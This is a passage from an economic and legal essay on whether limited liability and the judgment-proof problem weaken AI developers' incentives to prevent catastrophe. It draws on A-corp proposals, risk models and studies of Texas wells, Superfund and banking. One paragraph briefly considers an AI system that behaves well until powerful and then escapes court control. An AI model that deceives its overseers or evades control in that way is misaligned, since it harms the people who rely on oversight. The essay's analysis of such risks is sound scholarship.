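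This defence is stronger for debts to lenders, who accept the risk and charge for it, than for harm to strangers. It is also weaker for subsidiaries, because even if a parent had to pay for its subsidiary's accidents, the parent's shareholders could still lose no more than they had invested.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes extending limited liability to companies run by AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Agents can copy themselves, work in swarms and disappear, so a victim may be unable to find out which agent did the harm or whom to sue. Under the proposal, agents would act through an "A-corp", a company that has registered human owners and can hold property, make contracts and be sued. LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would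 make both AI agents and their owners easier to hold to account.

Arbel and colleagues recognise that limited liability might seem to protect an A-corp's owners from responsibility for harm. They reply that owners would still risk losing their stake in the A-corp, and would remain liable for harm they ordered or caused by negligently creating an AI system. Courts could also "pierce the corporate veil", or set limited liability aside, if an owner gave the A-corp too little money or used it for fraud. Arbel and colleagues argue that making an owner pay would deter nothing if no owner could practicably have prevented the harm.

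That last argument covers how carefully owners act, but not how much they use agents. An owner who cannot control an agent can still decide not to use it, and unlimited liability would give the owner a reason to consider that. Veil piercing is also less dependable than the reply implies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite for the limits of the doctrine, a man was accused of splitting his taxis among ten companies, each with two cabs and minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable.

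Arbel and colleagues also expect the A-corp to make the agents themselves careful, because after an accident a court could take away the money and computing power they need to achieve their goals. But an A-corp with $10,000 has only $10,000 to lose, so the agents running it have the same weak incentive as any other judgment-proof injurer. Arbel and colleagues accept that market pressure would not protect a pedestrian struck by an AI-driven car, who cannot choose a well-funded A-corp. They therefore want the law to eventually require registration, and they are open to unlimited liability if experience shows a need for it.

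They also consider an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do great harm. They argue that owning property through an A-corp would give such a system more to lose by turning against people, and that other A-corps would have reason to help stop it. But the threat of confiscation works only while courts can carry it out, so it would not deter a system that expected to escape their control.

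## When the decision-maker would die too

A company can protect its other assets by moving a dangerous project into a subsidiary, but this does not protect the people who run the company from a disaster that kills everyone. The standard models of insolvent injurers leave out the decision-maker's own risk of death because economists had in mind accidents such as oil spills, which rarely kill the shipowner.

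The omission matters for premise 4, that no other motive makes up for the missing liability. A bankrupt firm loses nothing more as the harm grows, but a founder who dies along with everyone else loses their life as well as the firm. As the possible death toll rises, the founder's loss stays at the value of the firm until the accident is large enough to kill the founder, then jumps and stays level again.

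### How much the founder's own life adds

Suppose a founder would give up $50 million to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. At that rate, the founder values their own life at $50 billion. Call this amount V. A founder who owns the whole company and cares about nobody else would choose the x that minimises

x + p(x)(y + V)

In the earlier worked example, the firm with $200 billion in assets spent $1.4 billion on care. Counting the founder's own life raises this to $1.8 billion and lowers the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.8%. If V were $2,000 billion, the founder would spend $6.2 billion. The best level of care against extinction was about $27 billion.

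Few founders own their whole company, which strengthens their motive to take care. A founder with a tenth of the shares pays only a tenth of the cost of care but would still die in a catastrophe. With V at $50 billion, this founder would want the company to spend $3.9 billion on care, about twice as much as a sole owner would. The other shareholders would die too, but the share price doesn't include the value of their lives, so a manager who looks only at the share price ignores it.

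Weil told Filan that he wants AI developers to be as cautious as if they owned the world and would lose all its value by destroying it. A selfish founder has only y and V to lose. The size of the shortfall depends on V, which economists have studied mainly for ordinary people and small risks.

### The official value of a statistical life

American regulators estimate how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts this at $14.2 million per expected death prevented, for analyses with a 2025 base year. At that value, a 1% risk of death costs one person $142,000, and a 1% risk of extinction costs the world's eight billion people about $1.1 quadrillion. A founder who expects to make $5 billion from a project might treat the $142,000 cost of the risk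 to their own life as a minor expense.

However, the official figure was not meant for such a person. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The agency stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

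The figure is an average, and the EPA recommends applying it regardless of age or income. That may be a fair way to judge a clean-air rule, but it is a poor guide to the choices of a billionaire, who can afford to pay far more than $142,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death.

The figure also describes small risks. The agency's rules typically reduce a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and a 1% risk is ten times that. Scaling the figure up to a 50% risk gives $7.1 million, but few people would accept a coin toss between dying and receiving $7.1 million. People cannot pay more than they own to avoid a large risk, but there is no such limit on what they may demand for accepting one. A founder who launches a dangerous project is accepting a risk in return for a gain, so the relevant amount is what the founder would demand.

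Even the ordinary value placed on a life implies that people should spend a great deal on preventing extinction for their own sake. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, used a round value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an American, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. In most of the cases he modelled, it was worth spending at least 1% of national output every year to reduce the risk from AI, even if people placed no value on future generations. The average level of justified spending across his simulations was above 8% of output.

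In the model, everybody contributes and everybody's money reduces the risk, so it doesn't show that selfishness is enough when a company acts alone. If a million people each pay $1,000, each gets $1 billion of protection for $1,000. A founder whose company pays for all of that protection gets the same benefit at a much higher price. A selfish founder could therefore favour a large public safety programme, and even vote for the tax to fund it, while refusing to have the company spend the same money alone.

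### Why money matters less to someone who may soon be dead

The more likely a person already is to die, the more it can make sense for them to pay for a given reduction in that risk. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) call this the "dead-anyway" effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*. Money is usually worth less to people after their death, so someone who will probably die gives up little by spending it.

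Russian roulette illustrates the effect. Removing one bullet from a six-chamber gun always cuts the chance of death by one in six. But a player should pay more to go from four bullets to three than from one to none. With three bullets left, the player still has an even chance of dying, in which case the money would have been of little use.

For a small reduction in risk, the most a person would pay per unit of risk is

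(value of living − value of being dead) / [(1 − p)a + pb]

where p is the present chance of death, a is the value of one more dollar to the person if they live, and b is its value if they die. If money is worthless to the dead, b is zero and the amount is proportional to 1/(1 − p). It doubles when the chance of death is 50%, but rises by only 2% when the chance is 2%. The arithmetic is the same as for Beard's discount on care, except that the money comes from the founder's own future instead of from accident victims.

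Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a "high-payment" effect that works in the opposite direction. A person who has already spent a lot on safety is poorer, so they value each remaining dollar more. In one of their examples, a person with wealth of 50 would pay as much as 15.7 to cut the risk of death from 25% to 18.75%. Either effect can be stronger, though the dead-anyway effect tends to dominate when the risk reduction is small or the initial risk is high. Having heirs can also reverse the dead-anyway effect, since a parent whose family depends on their income may value money more after death than before.

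Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, object that the original explanation assumes people cannot buy annuities or life insurance. Someone who buys an annuity gives up money that would have been left at death, when it is of no use to them, in exchange for a higher income while alive. Neither this objection nor the point about heirs applies to extinction, which would kill the heirs too. An annuity company funds the higher income with the money of customers who die early, and it could not do this if all its customers died on the same day.

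A founder who believed that AI would probably kill everyone should therefore be unusually willing to spend money on safety, but not by enough to match what everyone's lives are worth. If V, the value the founder places on their own life, is $50 billion, then everyone's lives, at the official value, are worth about two million times as much. The founder would have to be almost certain of dying for the dead-anyway effect to multiply their willingness to pay by two million.

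### How much extinction risk would be worth taking?

A founder also stands to gain from AI, and not only in money. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his first model, using AI for T years multiplies everyone's consumption by exp(gT), where g is the growth rate, and leaves humanity with a chance of exp(−δT) of surviving, where δ is the annual risk of extinction. It is worth continuing as long as

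δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk. The expected loss of life is worth 6% of consumption each year, less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, and they should stop when the loss reaches 10%. If the annual risk is 2%, the loss is 12% from the start, so they should not use the AI at all.

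How soon v reaches 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. People should then use the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit however much people consume, and they should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk is 4%.

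In his second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk that people take when they adopt AI. He calculates the highest risk worth taking if, without AI, growth would have been 2% a year and the death rate 1%.

| γ | Growth rises to 10% | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves | Consumption becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

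When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite consumption. A longer life directly offsets the risk of death, while extra consumption soon adds little to an already comfortable life.

Population size cancels out of these calculations because each person shares equally in the growth and the risk. A planner who cares about all eight billion people would therefore accept the same risk as one selfish person of average means. Jones acknowledges that, in the model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is 10% either way. Many people would reject this implication, though a selfish founder would see no difference between the two.

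Founders are richer than average, though, and Jones notes that richer people should be less willing to gamble. Suppose someone who consumes 100 times as much as the average American could increase that tenfold at some risk of immediate death. Jones's formulas imply that they should accept a risk of up to 18% if γ is 1. If γ is 2, they should refuse any risk above 0.13%, and even infinite consumption would not justify a risk of 0.15%. An average American with a γ of 2 should accept a risk of up to 13% for a tenfold increase.

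So a founder who stands to gain billions won't necessarily take the gamble, even though billions far exceed $142,000. The extra money may add almost nothing to a billionaire's life, and if so, the financial motive for taking a deadly risk is weak. But the model covers only consumption and length of life. A founder might also want fame, power or a place in history, and these may not lose their value as quickly as money does.

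### People who will otherwise die of ageing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) gives more weight to longer life. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die of something.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it raises life expectancy as long as

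(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever the risk is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

That model compares only launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models add the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer, and give less weight to distant years and very long lives. The best plan is then often to reach the necessary capability quickly and pause before full deployment, typically for months or a few years. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive, leaves future generations for later work, and says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

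Old and ill people should prefer an earlier launch because they are less likely to survive a delay. Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. A person with a 5% chance of dying from other causes over the next year gains from waiting that year only if the risk falls below 15.8%. For a person with a 0.1% chance, any fall below 19.9% is enough. (These figures count only the chance of living to see a successful launch.)

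Self-interest can give a founder a reason to hurry. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. But age alone doesn't determine whether someone favors rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

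### Five founders

Suppose five founders could each remove a 1% risk of extinction at a personal cost of $1 billion. At the official value of life, the safeguard is worth $1.1 quadrillion to the world, far more than it costs. One way to find out why a founder refuses it is to ask whether they would buy it if a court could survive the extinction and collect full damages. If they would, they were discounting the harm because nobody could collect.

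The first founder is young and selfish and values her own life at $50 billion. Removing a 1% chance of her own death is worth $500 million to her, which is less than the safeguard costs, so she doesn't buy it. She would buy it if the imaginary court existed. She mostly fits the argument about uncollectable harm, but she would buy the safeguard without any court if the risk were 3%. At a risk of one in a million, the figure in Weil's example, she would pay at most $50,000, so fear for her own life gives her almost no reason to guard against tiny risks.

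The second founder is old and selfish. He has about ten years to live and hopes AI will extend them, so he sees delay as a threat to his life. If the safeguard takes a year to build and he has a 5% chance of dying in that year, he may refuse it even if it is free, because it removes only a 1% risk. He too ignores everyone else's death, and the court would make him count it. But his hurry comes from his age, and he would feel it even if the AI could kill only him. Bostrom points out that a beloved grandchild could make someone in his position more patient.

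An altruistic founder already gives full weight to other people's lives, so she doesn't need a court to make her do so. She would pay the $1 billion if she had it. But she might still take risks that horrify her critics. Bostrom puts the number of people who die each day at 170,000, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. If she believes that AI would end nearly all these deaths and counts only people now alive, she will delay a launch by a year only if the delay reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If she also counts future generations, she will accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Her critics may think she is wrong about the ethics or the facts, but the difficulty of collecting damages doesn't explain her choice.

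The fourth founder believes that a rival will build the same system anyway, with the same 1% risk. He may value everyone's life fully and still refuse the safeguard, because he thinks it would slow his company down and let the rival launch first. In his view, the safeguard would change who causes the extinction but not how likely it is. If he instead thought his system would be safer than the rival's, he might see launching first as a precaution. The threat of damages might make him withdraw and leave the rival liable, but by his own reasoning the world would be no safer. Only a rule that also applied to the rival would help. His belief about the rival could also be an excuse for refusing the safeguard, as well as a reason.

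A fifth founder is convinced that the risk is negligible, so she would ignore the imaginary court as well.

The lack of anyone left to claim damages therefore explains the conduct of the two selfish founders, though only part of the older one's. Outsiders would struggle to tell the five founders apart, because all of them might refuse the same safeguard and give the same public reasons. Real founders can also have several of these motives at once.

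### Bets on extinction

If founders misjudge the risk, people with better judgement can't profit from an ordinary bet on extinction, because nobody would be alive to pay or collect. Such a bet is useful to them only if the person who doubts extinction pays first.

The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The bet works like a loan that Yudkowsky need not repay if the world ends. If he could otherwise have borrowed the $100 at 2% above inflation, he would have owed about $129 after 13 years, also adjusted for inflation. The bet is a better deal for him than that loan if he puts the chance of extinction above about 35%.

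Large bets of this kind are hard to arrange. Caplan has to trust Yudkowsky to repay him 13 years later, which is reasonable for $200 but not for $200 million. A lender would normally ask the borrower to set aside assets as security. But Yudkowsky benefits only if he can spend the money before the world ends, and he can't spend what he has set aside.

Short-selling has a similar defect. A short-seller borrows a share, sells it for $100, and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. Someone who correctly predicts that an AI company will cause human extinction gains nothing if the share is still worth $100 the day before, because afterwards there is no market in which to buy it back. The short-seller profits only if other investors' fear of extinction lowers the share price while there is still time to spend the winnings.

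Share prices also don't single out the company that creates the danger. If investors think there is a 1% chance of extinction this year, they have a reason to value every asset about 1% less. They can escape an ordinary risk of bankruptcy by buying something else, but moving their money from an AI developer to a brewery would not protect them from extinction, because the brewery's shares would become worthless too. A developer that doubled the risk would reduce the brewery's value by the same percentage as its own.

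### What interest rates can reveal

People who expect to die soon have little reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of extinction should therefore show up in long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation. If fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer more to attract their money. In a standard version of the model,

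real interest rate = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, and δ, γ and g have the same meanings as in Jones's model. A 3% annual chance of extinction adds about three percentage points to the interest rate.

Expecting a boom also raises interest rates, because people who think they will soon be much richer want to borrow and spend now. Chow and colleagues define a successful transformation by AI as one that raises world economic growth above 30% a year. High interest rates could therefore be a sign that investors expect extinction, extraordinary growth or some mixture of the two. Low rates would count against both. Chow and colleagues consider share prices a much more ambiguous signal, because a boom would raise company profits but also raise interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today.

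Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested the link with growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and professional forecasts of inflation in 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates. In an earlier post on the same idea, they observed that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

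If a later model is right, low interest rates do not show that investors have dismissed the possibility of transformative AI. In the model, summarized in a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human work and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the return on safe assets falls almost to zero. Investors demand a far higher return to hold shares instead, and the effect on bond yields is small and negative at every maturity.

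Neither model would show which founders were being careless. An interest rate reflects what savers across the economy expect, and it is the same for cautious and reckless developers.

The worldwide fall in AI-related shares on Monday 14 September 2026 is even harder to interpret. It came after leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The week before, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had said he was resigning, partly because people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. American senators were also discussing whether to make developers prove they were taking reasonable precautions.

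Investors had simpler reasons to sell than a growing fear of extinction, though that fear may have contributed. Slower development would mean lower sales for AI companies and their suppliers, and new laws could raise costs. Fear of extinction would have given investors no reason to prefer other shares to AI shares. It should have made them less willing to hold any long-term savings, which would have pushed up long-term interest rates. The fall is evidence that investors care about the pace of AI development, but it does not show that they had priced in extinction or that a developer's share price would fall if it risked causing it.

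## Evidence from oil, chemicals, banking and other industries

To learn how companies behave when they have less to lose, economists have studied industries where a law or court ruling changed what companies, or the people behind them, would have to pay after doing harm. Share prices and interest rates cannot show this behavior in a particular company. If the judgment-proof model is right, such a change should strongly affect companies that an accident would bankrupt and hardly affect those that could already pay in full. Some companies should also rearrange their businesses to keep assets out of victims' reach.

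### Small firms in hazardous trades

Workers who breathe in a dangerous substance may fall ill decades later, when the company that employed them no longer exists. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that this delay and the size of the eventual damages give large companies a reason to hand dangerous tasks to small, separate firms. They examined whether small corporations entered risky sectors faster after American liability rules changed in the early 1970s. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

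The study's main weakness is that it counted firms rather than illnesses. A small firm might take over hazardous work because it has lower costs or more experience, and the count doesn't show that the new firms were less careful than the companies they replaced.

Alberini and Austin, in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, looked at the pollution itself. American states passed their own toxic waste laws at different times, and only some of these laws made polluters strictly liable. Comparing states and years, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe. This result depends on a statistical model that accounts for the possibility that states adopted strict liability because of their pollution problems. They also found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number had not necessarily grown, which is a reason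 to doubt the 20% estimate.

The pattern also differs by chemical. In states with strict liability, small firms seem to have caused a disproportionate number of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills. For halogenated solvents, which include many industrial degreasers, the liability rule did not help explain spills after accounting for the number and type of factories in each state.

### Texas oil and gas producers

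When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it, because an unplugged well can pollute groundwater and leak methane. If the operator has gone out of business, the well becomes an "orphan" that the state has to deal with. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, which is a promise by a third party, such as an insurer, to pay clean-up costs up to a fixed amount if the operator does not. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied the law's effects.

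The price of the bond depended on the operator. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, insurers considered whether a firm could cover environmental costs and how safely it had operated. A firm that had relied on bankruptcy to limit its losses therefore faced a new expense, while a large firm with a clean record could get a bond cheaply.

Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months and firms could not change them, so Boomhower could compare firms that had already posted bonds with similar firms that had not. About 8,200 operators were producing oil or gas in the six years before the rule took effect. Most were tiny. A fifth had annual revenue below about $27,000, while the largest had $2.3 billion.

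Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives the share of firms that left the industry each year, counting only firms that were producing before 1997. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 (bond rule takes effect) | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
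| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Departures jumped among the smallest firms but did not change among the largest. After allowing for oil prices and other trends, Boomhower estimated that the rule raised the exit rate across all firms by five to seven percentage points. There was no similar jump in neighbouring Louisiana, which did not introduce the rule. Some of the small firms may have been about to leave anyway, since departures in 2003 fell well below their earlier level.

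Output from the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% once they had posted bonds, while licence renewals in other years had no such effect. Small firms also sold or gave up many of their sites. Among the smallest three-fifths of firms, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the year of the rule, against 9% in the surrounding years. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks it may have cost society more than it was worth. The theory predicts this effect on the activity level.

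After the rule took effect, firms leaving the industry abandoned about three wells a month in total, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter across the industry and by a third among the smallest 80% of firms, with no clear change among large ones. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69%.

The figure for blowouts is the least certain. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so nobody knows whether small firms accounted for the fall. When he used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall shrank to 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 97%. He also measured violations and blowouts from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any firm had to post a bond. Firms may have started preparing early, but the longer period leaves more room for other causes. Boomhower checked every other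 rule the regulator introduced or amended in those two years and found mostly procedural changes.

Part of the improvement came from safer firms replacing the small operators with the worst records, which left the market, so the study doesn't show how much more careful a given firm becomes when it has more to lose. Whether firms improved or were replaced may not matter to a regulator, but it would matter in an industry with only a handful of firms, where there might be no safer competitor to take over the work.

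The bonds were small. *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, in the Texas Observer, puts them at about $2,500 a well for large operators, when plugging a well costs $20,000 to $40,000. A bond covering roughly a tenth of the cost could evidently change who drilled, but it left the state to pay most of the rest when a firm failed. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the cost of dealing with the state's orphan wells had reached a record $202 million by May 2026, and attributes the increase to deeper wells, higher prices and a larger number of orphans.

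A newer study suggests that large firms can also escape these costs by selling their old wells. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. Owners sold low-value wells most often, usually to a smaller firm. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that five years after a sale, a well that had stopped producing was five percentage points less likely to be plugged than one that had stayed with its owner. The gap was about nine points between wells that large firms sold to small ones and wells that large firms kept.

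Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, which is that a small firm with low overheads can keep an old well profitable for longer. Wells that went to small firms were more likely to stay in production. But overall production after a sale was about the same as at wells that did not change hands, so greater efficiency is unlikely to explain all the sales. The seller may also have known that a well was in poor condition, in which case its condition, rather than the new owner's lack of money, might explain why it was not plugged.

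### Parent companies and the Bestfoods ruling

While the Texas rule increased what firms could lose, a 1998 US Supreme Court ruling reduced it for some parent companies. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses the ruling to test whether those companies' subsidiaries then polluted more.

The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, sometimes long after a factory has closed. A clean-up costs $43 million on average, and some cost far more. Akey and Appel mention three companies that faced claims of $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of the money.

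If a subsidiary cannot pay, the government may try to collect from its parent. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when it could do so. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled its subsidiary or merely had the power to. In others, the government had to meet the much stricter test for piercing the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was liable only if the government could pierce the veil or the parent had run the polluting site itself. The ruling gave parents in the first group of regions more protection but changed little for those in the second.

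Akey and Appel compared the two groups from 1994 to 2003 in a sample of 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. About half the plants were in regions where the ruling strengthened the parent's protection. After the ruling, those plants increased their releases of toxic chemicals into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%.

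Several details suggest that the ruling was the cause:

- Plants without a parent company, which had no reason to care about the ruling, did not pollute more.
- Releases into air and water, which Superfund mostly doesn't cover, did not clearly change either.
- The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with poor credit scores, for which a parent was most likely to end up paying.

The plants cut back on improvements to their production processes, such as new equipment that wastes less of a chemical, but they did not produce more or employ more people. The improvements fell by 15% to 17%, which is less than one percentage point because plants reported them for only about 5% of chemicals in a typical year. More subsidiaries also fell into the riskiest credit category, as one would expect if parents had less reason to keep them solvent. Investors apparently liked the prospect of the ruling.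 Shares in the more exposed parents gained about 1% in the days around the court hearing, though they did not move when the decision came out.

However, the pollution result depends heavily on the statistical method. Nearly 85% of the entries in the data are zero, because most plants release a given chemical into the air or water and none of it into the ground. To handle the zeros, Akey and Appel took the logarithm of one plus the number of pounds. On that scale, going from zero to 100 pounds counts as much as going from 100 pounds to about 10,000. Poisson regression, a common alternative, estimates the change in average pounds. On the same data, in the simplest version of the test, it gives a 5% fall, with a margin of error from a 27% fall to a 25% rise.

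That does not prove the ruling had no effect. Capponi and Qu (2025) show in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* that Poisson regression can itself be a poor choice when data contain many zeros and very uneven variation, and that the best method varies by dataset. They tested their approach on corporate defaults, credit ratings, patents and property investments, but not on toxic releases. Both results are consistent with many plants starting to release slightly more while total tonnage, which depends on a few very large polluters, changed too little to detect.

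The evidence on process improvements doesn't have this problem, because Akey and Appel recorded only whether a plant had made one. This evidence is therefore more reliable than the rest of the study, and it is also more relevant to the theory, since these improvements are a form of care. It supports a modest effect, as one should expect from a ruling that mattered only if a subsidiary became insolvent and that left other pollution laws in force.

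### Bankers who could lose their own money

Until the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks were personally liable if the bank failed. Under this "double liability", they lost their investment and could also have to pay up to the face value of their shares. *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking* (Esty, 1998) compared banks under stricter and looser versions of the rule. Banks under stricter versions held fewer risky assets and were less likely to buy more of them as their finances worsened, which is when the incentive for risk-shifting should be strongest.

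*Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) found more mixed results: banks with double liability were safer in calm periods, but not during widespread financial distress. One possible reason is that a general crisis also ruins the shareholders, so the threat of collecting from them deters less. A weakness of both studies is that states chose their own liability rules, and those that chose strict ones may have had safer banks for other reasons.

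*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares bankers working under the same banking laws. In nineteenth-century New England, a husband's creditors could traditionally take property that his wife had brought to the marriage. The states then passed laws protecting that property, but only for couples who married afterwards. Two bank presidents in the same town could have different amounts to lose if their banks failed, depending on when they had married.

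Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had married after a law was passed borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878, which shows that the risks were real and not just an accounting difference.

Bankers who married later may also have been younger or less experienced, which could have made them worse at their jobs. But inexperience alone would not explain why the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most, presumably those with the richest wives.

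Koudijs and colleagues also checked whether bankers with more to lose had withheld money from good businesses, as defenders of limited liability might predict. They looked at which of about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census had adopted steam power, a new technology that needed a large investment. Firms were more likely to use steam in counties with more bank capital, but it made no difference whether the bankers managing that capital had married before or after a law changed how much they could lose. This is only one technology in one region, and the bankers with more to lose were still far from facing unlimited losses. The result does suggest that people can have more at stake without giving up on every ambitious project.

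### Airlines and other companies short of money

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared American airlines' profits with their later safety records, without relying on a change in law. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. Ohlrogge found a similar pattern in water pollution by firms approaching bankruptcy, and Akey and Appel cite similar work linking financial distress to worker safety and product quality. Akey and Appel also found that pollution after Bestfoods rose about three times as much at plants whose parent companies were closer to distress, though they warn that these plants also differed in other ways.

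Rose's result has several possible explanations. An airline close to bankruptcy has less to lose from a crash, as the judgment-proof model assumes. It may also lack the cash for maintenance and training, in which case it would cut corners however much it cared about the consequences. Or bad management may make an airline both unprofitable and unsafe. Serious accidents are also so rare that a few crashes can change the results.

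Companies in trouble do not always take more risk. Akey and Appel list several studies that found no evidence of risk-shifting, including Gormley and Matsa (2011). *Growing Out of Trouble?* examined companies that faced a new threat of ruinous lawsuits because they had exposed their workers to substances later found to cause cancer. Many responded by buying unrelated businesses with steady earnings, and those with weak finances were especially likely to do so. That looks more like the survival motive, or managers protecting their own jobs, than like risk-shifting. The purchases also left victims with a larger company to sue, the reverse of what Ringleb and Wiggins had described.

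### How far the results carry over to a catastrophe

The studies are mainly evidence about premise 1, that a company's care depends on the loss it expects to bear. The Texas bonds raised the amount the injurer had at stake (y in the model), while Bestfoods and the New England marriage laws lowered it. Behaviour mostly changed in the predicted direction, even though the companies also had reputations to protect and regulators to answer to. Those motives did not fully make up for the missing liability, which also gives some support to premise 4.

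None of the studies varied L, the size of the harm, while keeping y the same. The claim that a company facing certain ruin will ignore any further harm therefore still rests on the model's arithmetic. It would be hard to test in these industries, because accidents large enough to bankrupt a company are unusual and ones a thousand times larger have never happened.

The Texas results do help clarify what counts as a small company. Large operators did not react to the bonds because they could already pay to plug their wells. The others were "small" because their wealth was low compared with the clean-up bill, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is small in the same sense if it could cause harm worth many trillions. But applying the Texas percentages to such a company would be a mistake, because a driller with revenue of $27,000 can leave the industry at little cost, whereas a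 very valuable company may have a strong motive to survive.

These industries also had a record to learn from. Texas operators ran thousands of wells and broke rules often enough for insurers to tell careful firms from careless ones. Banks published accounts, and within a few years a depression exposed the bad loans. An insurer has no such record from which to price a disaster that has never happened.

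None of the studies covers a harm that would also kill the person deciding how careful to be. Airlines come closest, since pilots die with their passengers, but the executives who set the maintenance budget are rarely on the plane. A parent company's directors could expect to survive the pollution from a landfill, and the bankers stood to lose their wives' property but not their lives. The studies therefore give no estimate of V, the value a founder places on staying alive.

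## Whether AI developers fit the argument

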